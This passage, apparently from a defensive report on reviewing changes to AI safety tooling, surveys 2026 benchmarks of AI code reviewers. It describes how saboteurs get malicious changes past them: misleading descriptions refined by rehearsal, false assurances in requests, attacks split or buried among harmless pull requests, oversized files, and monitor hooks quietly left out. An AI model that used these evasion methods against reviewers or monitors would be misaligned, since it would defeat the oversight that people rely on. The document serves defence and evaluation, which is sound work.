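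8. Refuse a change that is too large to review properly. For protected files, a reasonable starting limit is 200 changed lines, counting deletions, or ten files. Refuse a smaller change if an hour's reading isn't enough to explain what every part does, or if it contains a binary file that nobody can inspect. If it mixes renaming or reformatting with changes in behaviour, ask for those separately.

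Splitting a change creates its own risk, because pieces that look harmless separately can combine into a flaw. The author should submit the pieces as a linked series, and one reviewer should read the combined diff before the last piece is merged. If the combined diff is also too long for one sitting, the reviewer can read it over several, but should delay the final merge until the whole series makes sense.

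## How much AI reviewers catch

Few organisations have the staff to apply that procedure to every change, so an AI review may be the only close review most changes get. In tests published between August and November 2026, AI reviewers found between 8% and just over 80% of the known flaws. The tests differed in the models and tools used, how hard the flaws were, and what counted as finding one.

### How an AI reviewer works through a change

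An AI reviewer starts with the diff, the metadata and usually a copy of the repository. The program around the model lets it open files, search the code and run commands. The model uses the result of each step to choose what to look at next.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave their reviewers fairly typical instructions. Each reviewer had to start with the changed functions, follow the code that calls them and the code they call, and check whether the change broke an assumption made elsewhere, such as the maximum size of an input. For each suspected flaw, it had to report the location, a way to trigger it and the consequence.

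AI reviewers mostly work out what code would do by reading it, as a human reader does. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) logged the steps of ten models. Opening files took 39% of the steps and searching took 36%, while only 8% ran any code. Models also differ in how long they review. Half of Claude Opus 5's reviews had ended by step 35, and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's by step 17.

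The reviewer produces a list of findings, usually ranked by severity. The ranking matters because busy people read the top of a list. Models rank fairly well, and in the same tests, 89% of the correct findings were among the reviewer's first three.

Commercial products add more stages. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes several agents that each look for a different class of problem, followed by a step that checks their findings against the code's behaviour. A review takes 20 minutes on average and neither approves nor blocks the change. Anthropic says a project can adjust what the product flags by adding an instruction file to its repository. That file is part of the reviewer's instructions, so it belongs on the protected list.

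Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced Code Review. These figures don't measure how many flaws reviewers still miss.

An AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each with one known defect. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, wrote useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. The best of the other set-ups, which used older models and simple procedures, found about a third. A team that judges its AI reviewer by whether developers like the comments could badly misjudge how many defects it finds.

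### Real changes that introduced vulnerabilities

SecPRBench, which Yihan Yang's group published in October 2026, comes closest to testing whether an AI reviewer would have stopped a real vulnerability. It uses the 265 original changes that introduced security flaws into nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser, the encryption library OpenSSL and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. These changes also contain whatever else the developer was working on, whereas many other security tests start from the later fix and undo part of it, so the diff centres on the lines involved in the flaw.

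To confirm that a change had introduced the flaw, Yang and colleagues ran the same test attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair. The attack had to succeed on the middle version and fail on the other two. Automated checks of this kind settled 217 cases, and people judged the other 48. The AI reviewers had no project history or web access, so they couldn't look up the fix.

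Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, compared each review with the known flaw. It gave credit only if a finding explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which protection is missing or wrong. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers tested, so it judged its own reviews, but its score changed by only one flaw when an older model judged them instead.

| Model | All 265 flaws | The 86 logic errors | Estimated cost per change | Minutes per change |
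|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 69.8% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 67.4% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 62.8% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 61.6% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 44.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 43.0% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 44.2% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 18.6% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The top four models are too close to separate statistically, and even all eight together missed 23 flaws.

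The logic-error column is more relevant to safety tooling. Many of the other flaws let an attacker corrupt a program's memory, a familiar danger in languages such as C. A logic error is code that runs normally but does the wrong thing, such as a monitor that loads every category of dangerous actions except one. The eight models' average recall was 73% for memory flaws and 51% for logic errors. About a third of the logic errors came from V8, where reviewers did badly in general, but the gap remained in the other projects. Recall also fell from about 70% when the evidence for a flaw was in one file to under 40% when it was spread over five or more.

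Reviewers who missed a flaw had usually looked in the right place. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a different problem in a file that held the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release, so the program could go on using memory it no longer owned. All eight reviewers reported something in the file with the flaw. Four said the program never released the memory, which is close to the opposite mistake, and the three OpenAI models reported a logic error.

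A developer who trusts one of these wrong explanations will repair the wrong thing, see the comment resolved and merge the flaw. Wrong explanations also make it easy to overrate a reviewer, because most of the misses would count as catches if any comment on the right file were enough.

SecPRBench doesn't provide a false-positive rate, but Yang and colleagues also had the models review a version of each change that included the later repair. Claude Opus 5.5 still reported at least one problem in 85% of these versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60%. Some of those findings may have been real flaws that nobody had recorded. Even so, a project that blocked every change with a finding would block most of its own repaired code, so it needs a stricter rule for which findings block a change.

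### Ordinary bugs in public and company code

CRBugBench, also from October 2026, covers bugs in general, most of them unrelated to security. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large repositories at one company. Human reviewers caught the bug before the merge in half of the open-source tasks, and in the rest it was merged and fixed later. An AI reviewer succeeded if one of its top five findings matched the bug.

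The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the open-source bugs, at an average of $2.97 and about ten minutes per change. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that had got through. The lower figure better indicates what an AI reviewer could add to an existing process, because those bugs had got past whatever review the project had.

Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% in the same test. SecPRBench shows a similar improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The newer model found 58 flaws that the older one missed, and missed four that the older one found. Recall figures from early 2026 are therefore a poor basis for choosing a reviewer now, and October's figures will probably be outdated just as quickly.

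Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on company code. One reason is that only 22.8% of the company's bugs could be detected from the diff alone, compared with 46.1% of those in the open-source projects. According to Yang and colleagues, that difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The models also can't have learned the company's private code in training.

An internal monitor or evaluation harness has two disadvantages for a reviewer. It is usually private, and whether a change to it is safe depends on facts outside the diff, such as which actions the monitor must see. Writing those facts down where the reviewer will read them takes little effort and should help, though CRBugBench doesn't measure how much. The document needs the same protection as the code, since a false statement in it could mislead every later reviewer.

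CRBugBench confirms that AI reviewers fail most often at diagnosing the bug. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%.

In a statistical model of the results, reviewers did worse on larger diffs, on diffs that mixed several kinds of file, and on pull requests meant to fix a bug. Their odds of success on bug fixes were roughly half those on new features of similar size. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer checking whether a fix works may pay less attention to what else it changes. Attackers often present their changes as small fixes, as in the PHP break-in, so a "bug fix" to safety tooling deserves at least as much scrutiny as a new feature.

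### Verdict and diagnosis

A review contains a verdict, which is the decision to block the change or let it through, and a diagnosis, which is the flaw it names and the evidence for it. Chen and colleagues designed MalPR-Bench, the August 2026 collection of 89 malicious and 50 harmless pull requests, to score these separately. Each malicious case has an answer key, fixed before any reviewer saw it, and a review earns up to three marks:

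- V, if it blocks the change.
- I, if it identifies the actual flaw, including the affected behaviour, the missing or broken protection and the consequence.
- E, if it has also earned I and supports the essential points with correct facts and locations in the code.

An attributable block requires all three conditions, so A = V ∧ I ∧ E. A broad category such as "authorization issue" doesn't satisfy I, because a maintainer couldn't tell from it what to repair.

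In one case, a change let users resume a paused task by supplying its ID number. The code never checked that the task belonged to the user's project, so a user could resume someone else's task and read its stored conversation. The commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. Blocking the change was correct, but fixing the reported problem would not have added the missing check.

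That case is one of twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities in working projects. CodeRabbit and PRGuard, the reviewer that Chen and colleagues built, each blocked ten of the twelve. PRGuard explained all ten of its blocks correctly, while CodeRabbit explained only four of its ten correctly. The comparison is biased towards PRGuard, because an earlier PRGuard run with a different language model had found these twelve cases. Still, CodeRabbit's other six blocks are good evidence that a reviewer can reach a correct verdict from a wrong diagnosis.

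An AI reviewer can also identify a flaw without blocking the change. PRGuard running on GPT-5.5 named the flaw in all 37 malicious pull requests that remove an existing protection, but blocked only 26. If a project had relied only on the verdict, it would have merged the other 11 dangerous changes despite correct warnings. For safety tooling, a person should read the findings even when the AI reviewer approves.

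PRGuard wrongly blocked five of the 50 harmless changes with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek, for false-positive rates of 10% and 8%. CodeRabbit reviewed only six of the 50 and blocked none. This is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because a reviewer that wrongly blocked a quarter of such changes would still have almost a one-in-five chance of blocking none of six.

The AI reviewers' verdicts also varied between runs on the same code. When Chen and colleagues repeated 44 of the reviews, the verdict changed in eight cases with GPT-5.5 and in eleven with DeepSeek. If an AI reviewer blocks a change to safety tooling, the block should therefore stand until a person clears it, even if a later run approves the change.

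### Missing checks and removed checks

The gap between verdict and diagnosis is widest where a change ought to include a check and doesn't. CodeRabbit and PRGuard, using DeepSeek, both reviewed 31 of the malicious pull requests, including the twelve production cases:

| Type of flaw | Reviewer | Blocked | Named the actual flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or removed code (17 cases) | PRGuard | 13 | 13 |
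| | CodeRabbit | 15 | 13 |
| Missing check (14 cases) | PRGuard | 9 | 9 |
| | CodeRabbit | 9 | 3 |

Another comparison in MalPR-Bench supports this. PRGuard named the flaw in all 37 changes that removed a protection, whichever language model it used, but in only three of the seven changes that left out one part of a security fix. Seven is a small sample, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation.

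A diff shows a check that the change deletes, but not one that the author never wrote. To catch such an omission, the reviewer has to find comparable code that has the check, or a rule that requires it, and then argue that the new code needs it too. CodeRabbit found the flaw in 16 of 24 cases where the evidence was in files that the change touched, and in none of the seven where the evidence was elsewhere. CodeQL, a conventional tool that searches code for known patterns of error, didn't find the flaw in any of the 21 cases it could analyse.

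Safety tooling is especially exposed to this kind of flaw because it checks only what other code sends to it. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a new way to run commands and doesn't connect it to the monitor. The diff removes nothing, and every line it adds works. The monitor's code is unchanged and passes all its tests. A reviewer can see the problem only by knowing that the agent's other tools are connected to the monitor. A saboteur would probably find it easier to get this change accepted than one that deletes a call to the monitor.

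It helps to give the AI reviewer a specific question, such as "Which existing code does the same job as each new path, and which checks does it apply?" A better remedy is to design the system so that every command must pass through one gateway, because a new tool then can't bypass the monitor by leaving out the call to it.

### Changes that someone meant to be malicious

The flaws in SecPRBench were accidents, and the cases in MalPR-Bench come from accidents or from researchers' edits to real fixes. Datadog's system is one of the few with a published record against people and agents who intended harm. Lamb and colleagues report that its first version had a balanced accuracy above 93.5% on the company's test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless changes that the tool clears, so recall must have been above 87% even if the tool cleared every harmless change.

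*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a later version that works in two stages. A cheap model screens every change. If it flags anything suspicious, a stronger model investigates with tools, for example by checking the author's history or looking for commits that the author made and then quietly reversed.

On 690 test diffs, the investigation stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to zero. That works out to about 18 errors before and one after, so the remaining error was presumably a missed attack. Doutre and colleagues don't say how many of the 690 diffs were malicious, so the recall is unknown, and one miss could mean one attack in ten or one in two hundred.

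The stronger model never sees a change that the cheap one clears, so Datadog made the first stage more likely to flag changes. It also added a simple program that compares web addresses in the code with a list of likely imitations of Datadog's own, because the cheap model had accepted such imitations as genuine. The company now scans other people's software packages too, and detected 95.5% of the packages in its collection of confirmed malicious software. It estimates that scanning a package of median size costs 2.5 cents.

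The system has also faced a live attack. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that an account claiming to be an AI agent opened two malicious pull requests on one of Datadog's public projects on 27 February 2026. The first alert arrived 33 seconds after the first pull request. By then, the project's automation had tried and failed to run the attacker's code. The second pull request came 18 minutes later, and its code ran within 15 seconds.

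The AI reviewer correctly flagged the attack very quickly, but the attacker still ran code inside Datadog's build system. Branch and tag protection kept the attacker out of the main code, and the workflow held no important secrets. Even fast alerts from an AI reviewer can't replace those controls.

Datadog sells this product and tested it on its own data. The attacks in that data mostly steal credentials or run an intruder's commands. The company reports no results for changes that quietly narrow what a monitor detects, so its figures are probably too optimistic for safety tooling.

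A saboteur may also spread an attack over several pull requests. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested this in *PRWeaver* with 208 working attacks on ten open-source projects. They used three review tools, each with two language models, most of them small or a generation old. These six reviewers detected between 42% and 79% of the attacks when each attack arrived in one pull request. Splitting the attacks made no reviewer do worse, and most did slightly better, by up to five percentage points. A split attack gives the reviewer several chances to notice something.

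Ordinary work around the attack reduced detection more. Detection fell by 5 to 13 percentage points when 16 harmless pull requests came between the pieces of the attack, and by 10 to 18 points when each piece shared a pull request with genuine work under a description that covered both. The largest drop occurred when the reviewer read many pull requests in one session. Three reviewers detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they reviewed each pull request separately, but only 16% to 22% when the same session included 24 harmless pull requests.

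An AI reviewer should therefore start afresh for each pull request, and a project should send back changes to safety tooling that mix unrelated purposes. Reading a linked series of changes as one combined diff is still worthwhile, because they all belong to the same piece of work.

In one PRWeaver case, the reviewer accurately described two changes that loosened the rules for staying logged in, but took them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience and reported no problem. The same could easily happen with changes to a monitor, where raising an alarm threshold may be sensible tuning or sabotage. An AI reviewer for safety tooling should report every loosened rule, even when it looks intentional, and let a person decide whether anyone authorised it.

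### Choosing a reviewer

The choice of model makes the largest difference in these tests. In SecPRBench, the best model scored almost 46 percentage points higher than the worst, and price is a poor predictor of quality. Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as GLM 5.3 at less than a tenth of the cost. Newer models usually do better, but in CRBugBench some missed bugs that their predecessors had found, so it is worth testing a new model on known flaws from the project's history before switching.

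Running a model inside a security tool can lower or raise its recall. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for security scans, and its recall on SecPRBench fell by 8.3 points, to 47.5%, at about five times the cost. The tool often reported nothing, possibly to avoid false alarms, but the test can't show whether it avoided them. Anthropic's Defending Code set-up raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, while the median cost per change rose from $0.35 to $3.65.

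In CRBugBench, asking models for a more comprehensive list of findings improved recall by up to 5.8 points and cost about 10% more, though it barely helped the strongest model. Letting a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reason for longer raised its recall from about 36% to 57% but cost 23 times as much.

The reviewer also needs access to the repository. Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard on twelve pull requests with missing checks. Given only the diff, it blocked one using GPT-5.5 and none using DeepSeek. The complete tool, which gathers related code from elsewhere in the repository, blocked six using GPT-5.5 and five using DeepSeek.

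Chen and colleagues also let a Codex agent search whole repositories freely, but this access wasn't always enough for it to identify the flaw. It named the flaw in three of four cases where the evidence was in the changed files. In three cases where it had to find similar code elsewhere, it never named the flaw, although it blocked the change in four of six runs. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that reviewers should get help finding the comparable code, either from a tool that collects it automatically or from a list that the maintainers keep.

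At Datadog's volume of 10,000 pull requests a week, an AI reviewer at $0.44 per change would cost $4,400 a week, and one at $2.97 would cost about $30,000. Both are far cheaper than the sixty people needed to read every change. If about 100 of those changes touch safety tooling, reviewing them with even the Defending Code set-up would cost around $400 a week.

The larger expense is the time people spend checking the findings. On changes that already included the repair, Defending Code reported an average of 6.2 problems, compared with 2.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 on its own. At 100 changes a week and five minutes per finding, staff would spend about 52 hours a week checking 620 findings from Defending Code, or about 18 hours checking 220 from Claude Opus 5.5.

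## How AI reviewers are misled and what restores their accuracy

Whoever writes a sabotaged change also writes the text that comes with it, and can use that text to mislead the reviewer. Most tests so far have not included this tactic. When it is used, some models miss nearly all the sabotage, while others lose only a few points of accuracy. Hiding the text from the reviewer has worked best of the defences researchers have tested.

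### The framing effect

The framing effect is the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on how someone presents them. A code reviewer subject to this effect approves code described as safe but flags identical code without that description.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured this with 247 files that each contained a known vulnerability and 250 repaired files. They gave every file to six models under five conditions that differed only in how the request introduced the code. One request was neutral, one hinted at a flaw, one asserted a flaw, one hinted that the file was secure, and one asserted that it was secure. The table compares the neutral request with the one asserting that the file was secure.

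| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: called safe | Repaired files flagged: neutral | Repaired files flagged: called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
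| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, but the 97.2% was not evidence of skill, because with the neutral request the model flagged almost every file, repaired or not. Some flags on repaired files pointed to real, unrelated bugs, but in a sample of 240 that the researchers checked by hand, three-quarters were false alarms.

The researchers also checked the reasons that models gave for flagging the vulnerable files. Combining those results with the detection rates shows that Claude Opus 4.5 named the actual flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files under the neutral request and about 55% when the files were described as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 41% and 44%. For these two models, the assurance mostly removed flags on vulnerable files that had been raised for the wrong reasons. Under the same assurance, GPT-4o-mini correctly explained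 eight of 247 flaws.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found a similar pattern in eight models, most of them newer. They varied the author's reputation, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier security check. In each case, recall and the false-positive rate rose and fell together, by almost the same number of percentage points. The surrounding text changed how readily a model called code vulnerable but hardly changed its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Giving an AI reviewer more alarming instructions is therefore a poor remedy, since it adds about as many false alarms as correct detections.

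It was generally easier to persuade a model to overlook flaws that it could recognise only by reasoning about the program's behaviour than flaws with a recognisable pattern. The author's reputation shifted recall by an average of 17 percentage points for the first kind and 9 for the second. Sabotage of safety tooling, such as the monitor's missing category, is probably mostly of the first kind.

### Deployed reviewers and authors who adapt

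In the framing experiment, the false assurance was part of the request to the model. An outside contributor can't write that request, so Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested whether the text of a pull request can mislead the model. They chose 33 past vulnerabilities in 20 projects that use Claude Code or CodeRabbit for review, and proposed reversing the fix for each one in isolated copies of the projects.

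With a plain description, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Adding generic reassurance almost never helped. In 264 attempts, it produced only one approval from a reviewer that had rejected the plain version, and that reviewer then rejected the same pull request in all five repeat reviews. Reassurance sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious, because the code contradicted it. But an author who could test the description on a private copy of the reviewer and revise it eventually got 32 of the 33 changes accepted.

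*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in February. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and compared how often eight models found it without comments and with comments that falsely presented the code as safe. The comments' effect on detection rates ranged from a gain of five percentage points to a loss of four, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 95% to 94%. Three open-source models found only 53% to 72% of the flaws without comments, but the comments misled them no more than they misled the other models.

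Both results can be true, because the studies tested different things. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never revised them, and Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that fixed, generic claims have little effect. The large drops in their framing experiment came from assurances in the request. Models learn to follow requests, whereas a comment is part of the material under review. Thornton's programs were also short, typically 15 to 60 lines, so reviewers had little code to search for evidence of the flaw, while half the files in the framing experiment had more than about 700 lines. And with 100 programs, Thornton could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

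A detailed argument about the specific change, written by someone who has had a chance to practise, is therefore much more dangerous to a maintainer than a comment that merely declares the code secure, which poses little risk.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato et al., 2026) compared AI reviewers on 1,062 changes that put known vulnerabilities back into open-source projects, presented with 15 kinds of misleading description. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every kind of description, while weaker models rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective kinds. Claims that the reviewers could not check misled them most, and claims that the diff contradicted were easier to catch. Of the changes that GLM-5 approved under the description that misled it most, it rejected over 80% when the same code had other descriptions.

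The gap between strong and weak models results partly from how the test was made. Melo and colleagues kept a change only if Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had wrongly approved it, and included both models among the eight reviewers. The test also has no harmless changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The instructions didn't mention security, which makes the test harder than a well-configured review should be.

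### Very large files

An AI reviewer can miss malicious code simply because the file is large. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports a test of seven models on 100 scripts that the company knew to be malicious or abusive. The models detected close to 100% of scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. Misleading comments had less effect. A few scattered ones lowered detection, but detection reached 99% when they made up more than a quarter of a file, because the repetition looked suspicious.

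Size may not be the only reason models missed malicious code in the large scripts. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits, which could have removed some of the malicious code, although it reports that models also missed malicious code in scripts that fitted. The large scripts also consisted mostly of bundled library code, so they differed from the small ones in more than length. Three megabytes is tens of thousands of lines, far more than an ordinary pull request contains, but a change that adds a bundled third-party library can easily reach that size. Reviewers of safety tooling should ask for the library as a separate, pinned dependency.

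### Hiding the author's text

Alexopoulos and colleagues removed some of the text from the adaptive author's 32 accepted changes and had the same reviewers assess them again. In the table, unclear verdicts count as acceptances.

| What the reviewer saw | Accepted by Claude Code (of 17) | Accepted by CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the adaptive author's text | 17 | 15 |
| Description hidden | 5 | 11 |
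| Description and commit message hidden | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments hidden | 1 | 4 |
| All three hidden | 1 | 3 |
| Plain text with no persuasion, for comparison | 1 | 3 |

Hiding the description led to rejection in 16 of the 32 cases, 12 with Claude Code and four with CodeRabbit. Hiding the commit message and comments as well led to rejection in 12 of the remaining 16. With CodeRabbit, either the commit message or the comments alone could get one misleading case accepted, so a project that adopts this defence should hide all three.

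The four changes that still passed were the same four that had passed with plain text, so the persuasion no longer had any effect. One restored a weakness that affects only a setup the project doesn't recommend. The other three passed because of a fault in CodeRabbit's pipeline, and CodeRabbit rejected all three when the researchers simulated a fix for the fault.

This is the strongest result for any defence here, but it only restores the reviewer's ordinary recall. Recall was high in this test because the changes undid known security fixes, and the project's history could reveal them. With new flaws, a reviewer that ignores the author's text will still miss those it would ordinarily miss. The adaptive author also hadn't prepared for a reviewer that couldn't see the text, and still controlled the code, including function and variable names.

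Hiding a change's description from the model can remove explanations of assumptions that the diff doesn't show. Shahriar and colleagues suggest hiding the description while the model judges security, then using it to check whether the code does what the author says. They haven't tested this, but it suits safety tooling well. If the model reports in the first pass that a monitor no longer covers a category of dangerous actions, and the author described the change as a tidy-up, the mismatch is itself a reason to stop the merge.

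### Removing comments, adding evidence and warning the model

Removing only the comments is a weaker measure. When Thornton stripped them from the misleading versions, detection rose from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat and by one point for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Thornton explains the drops by arguing that weaker models rely on comments to work out what code is meant to do, so they lose useful information along with the false claims. That is plausible, since a model can notice a flaw by comparing a comment with what the code does. But DeepSeek's drop may be due to chance, because its 89% is its score on the code without comments, and Thornton's test had found no statistically significant difference between that score and 93%.

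An AI reviewer can also read the code twice, once with comments and once without, and report everything it finds in either pass. This raised overall detection to 96.1% but doubled the cost. Giving the model warnings from a static analysis tool such as CodeQL raised detection slightly more, to 96.9%, and caught 27 of the 57 flaws that models had missed.

The static analysis result probably overstates how well the method works. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could detect every flaw in the collection, so a useful hint was always available. CodeQL's failure on MalPR-Bench shows that there is often no such hint. These hints take few resources and are worth adding, but they will seldom reveal that someone has left a check out of a monitor. Thornton didn't measure false alarms for any of these methods, and reporting the findings of both passes is likely to produce more of them.

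The cheapest defence is an instruction to distrust whatever the author says. In Thornton's test, it cut the number of misses caused by misleading comments from 14 to four. Shahriar and colleagues tried a detailed warning against stronger pressure, on flaws that each model had already caught under neutral conditions:

| Model | Caught flaws then judged safe, no warning | With the detailed warning |
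|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 93% | 88% |

The warning helped Gemini and GPT a lot but made Claude worse, and the study doesn't explain why. An organisation that relies on such an instruction has to test it on the exact model it uses and retest it after every upgrade. Removing the text is more dependable than telling the model to ignore it.

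### Defences that are still only proposals

Limiting how much the model reads follows from Cloudflare's finding, but Cloudflare didn't test it as a defence. The company recommends that when a script is too long, the system should keep the working code and drop library code and standard headers. Cutting code without regard to what it does is risky, because the cut may remove the flaw itself. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in research on language models and security, found that this could happen with short input limits, which cut off a large share of vulnerable functions.

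Shorter code isn't always easier for models to judge. *SoK* (2025) reports that they did better on functions of 90 lines or more than on very short ones. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that adding the functions that call the code, or that it calls, did not consistently improve accuracy. However, those tests judged individual functions, and a reviewer can often spot a missing check only by comparing the code with code elsewhere. Projects should therefore limit the size of the change but let the reviewer look up the rest of the repository as needed. The 200-line limit suggested for human reviewers would keep a diff far below the sizes at which Cloudflare saw detection fall sharply. If a change is too big, the project should send it back instead of letting the system trim it.

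Another proposal, from Melo and colleagues, is for reviewers to list what the pull request claims, then check each claim against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests and the history. Cloudflare recommends something similar for claims that a script is safe. Neither has measured whether a separate checking step improves detection. SEVRA-Bench results provide indirect support, since GPT-5.5, one of the strongest reviewers, also investigated more thoroughly than most. However, it still approved some bad changes when the description gave a coherent reason for them.

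For safety tooling, reviewers could accept a claim only when they can cite the code that proves it. If the author says that another module now handles the category missing from the monitor, the reviewer would have to name the file and line. Reviewers should confirm earlier approvals and passing tests in the hosting platform's records, not rely on the description.

In the results from Alexopoulos and colleagues, the only change that the adaptive author never got accepted used a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged that function every time, whatever the description said. A persuasive description can't change the result of a fixed rule like this. A project could write similar rules for its monitor, such as requiring a named person's approval for any change that shortens the list of dangerous actions.

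The last proposal is a second AI review whose model and instructions outsiders don't know. Nobody has tested this directly, but Alexopoulos and colleagues' results suggest that attackers gain a lot from revising their changes in response to the reviewer's feedback. For 17 changes that had passed only after revision, the researchers produced 170 new versions without using any feedback. The reviewers accepted only 16 of these, and none of the 16 passed all five repeat reviews. Secrecy would not have stopped everything, because 15 of the original 33 changes had passed on the first attempt, before the author had seen any feedback.

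The second review should use a different model and hide the author's explanatory text. Its detailed findings should go to a maintainer first, because an author who receives them automatically can learn from each rejection how to pass. Any AI agent that proposes changes must not have access to the review's instructions, since an agent with access to the company's repositories could rehearse getting past the review as well as an outsider can. Some rehearsal will happen on the project's own pages and leave a record there, so a rejected change that comes back with the same code and a better explanation should go straight to a person.

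## Combining people and AI reviewers in one decision

A second reviewer adds protection only by catching what the first one missed. Different AI reviewers often miss the same flaws, and a person who reads an AI's comments first tends to look where the AI pointed. An organisation that uses several reviewers therefore has to make sure they search separately.

### Correlated misses

If reviewers made independent errors, the chance that all of them missed a flaw would be the product of their individual miss rates. SecPRBench, the collection of 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities, makes it possible to check this. For the eight reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested, multiplying the miss rates gives:

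0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.000185

For 265 flaws, that gives an expected 0.05 flaws missed by all eight reviewers. In fact, all eight missed the same 23 flaws, more than 400 times as many.

| Reviewers combined | Flaws all would miss if errors were independent | Flaws all missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 58 | 58 |
| With GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 | 3.5 | 27 |
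| With Claude Opus 5.5 as well | 0.9 | 24 |
| All eight | 0.05 | 23 |

Adding two strong reviewers to Grok more than halved the misses, but the next five removed only four more.

Reviewers can miss the same flaws without sharing any bias, because some flaws are harder to find. Suppose a fifth of all flaws are hard, and each of two reviewers finds 95% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then finds 78% of all flaws. If their errors were independent, about 5% of flaws would get past both reviewers, but in this example 16% would, nearly all of them hard.

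Yang and colleagues list difficulty as one possible explanation for the 23 flaws, along with shared training data, overly strict answer keys and errors by the model that graded the reviews. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The cause matters when deciding whether to add a person. A person might easily spot a flaw that the models miss because of their training, but would probably also struggle with one that is hard to find. Thirteen of the 23 were logic errors, the kind most relevant to safety tooling, although logic errors made up only a third of the collection.

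An author can also cause reviewers to miss the same bug. Yang and colleagues report an example from CRBugBench, the October 2026 test on ordinary bugs. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both described behaviour that the code failed to implement. Every model endorsed the faulty line, so adding more reviewers who read the same text would not have helped.

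Changing the review procedure may help more than adding another model. Eight reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5, all missed the flaws in 23 changes. Using Anthropic's Defending Code set-up, Opus 5.5 completed reviews of 22 of them and found six of the flaws. However, each of those six reports contained between 14 and 32 findings, and a person would have had to pick out the right one.

### Rare sabotage and false alarms

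Each added reviewer that can block a change also adds false alarms. If one of 10,000 changes is sabotaged, a reviewer with 75% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would block about 500 harmless changes and an expected 0.75 sabotaged ones, so a given block would have about a 1 in 670 chance of being right. A second reviewer with the same error rates could raise the number of false alarms to about 975.

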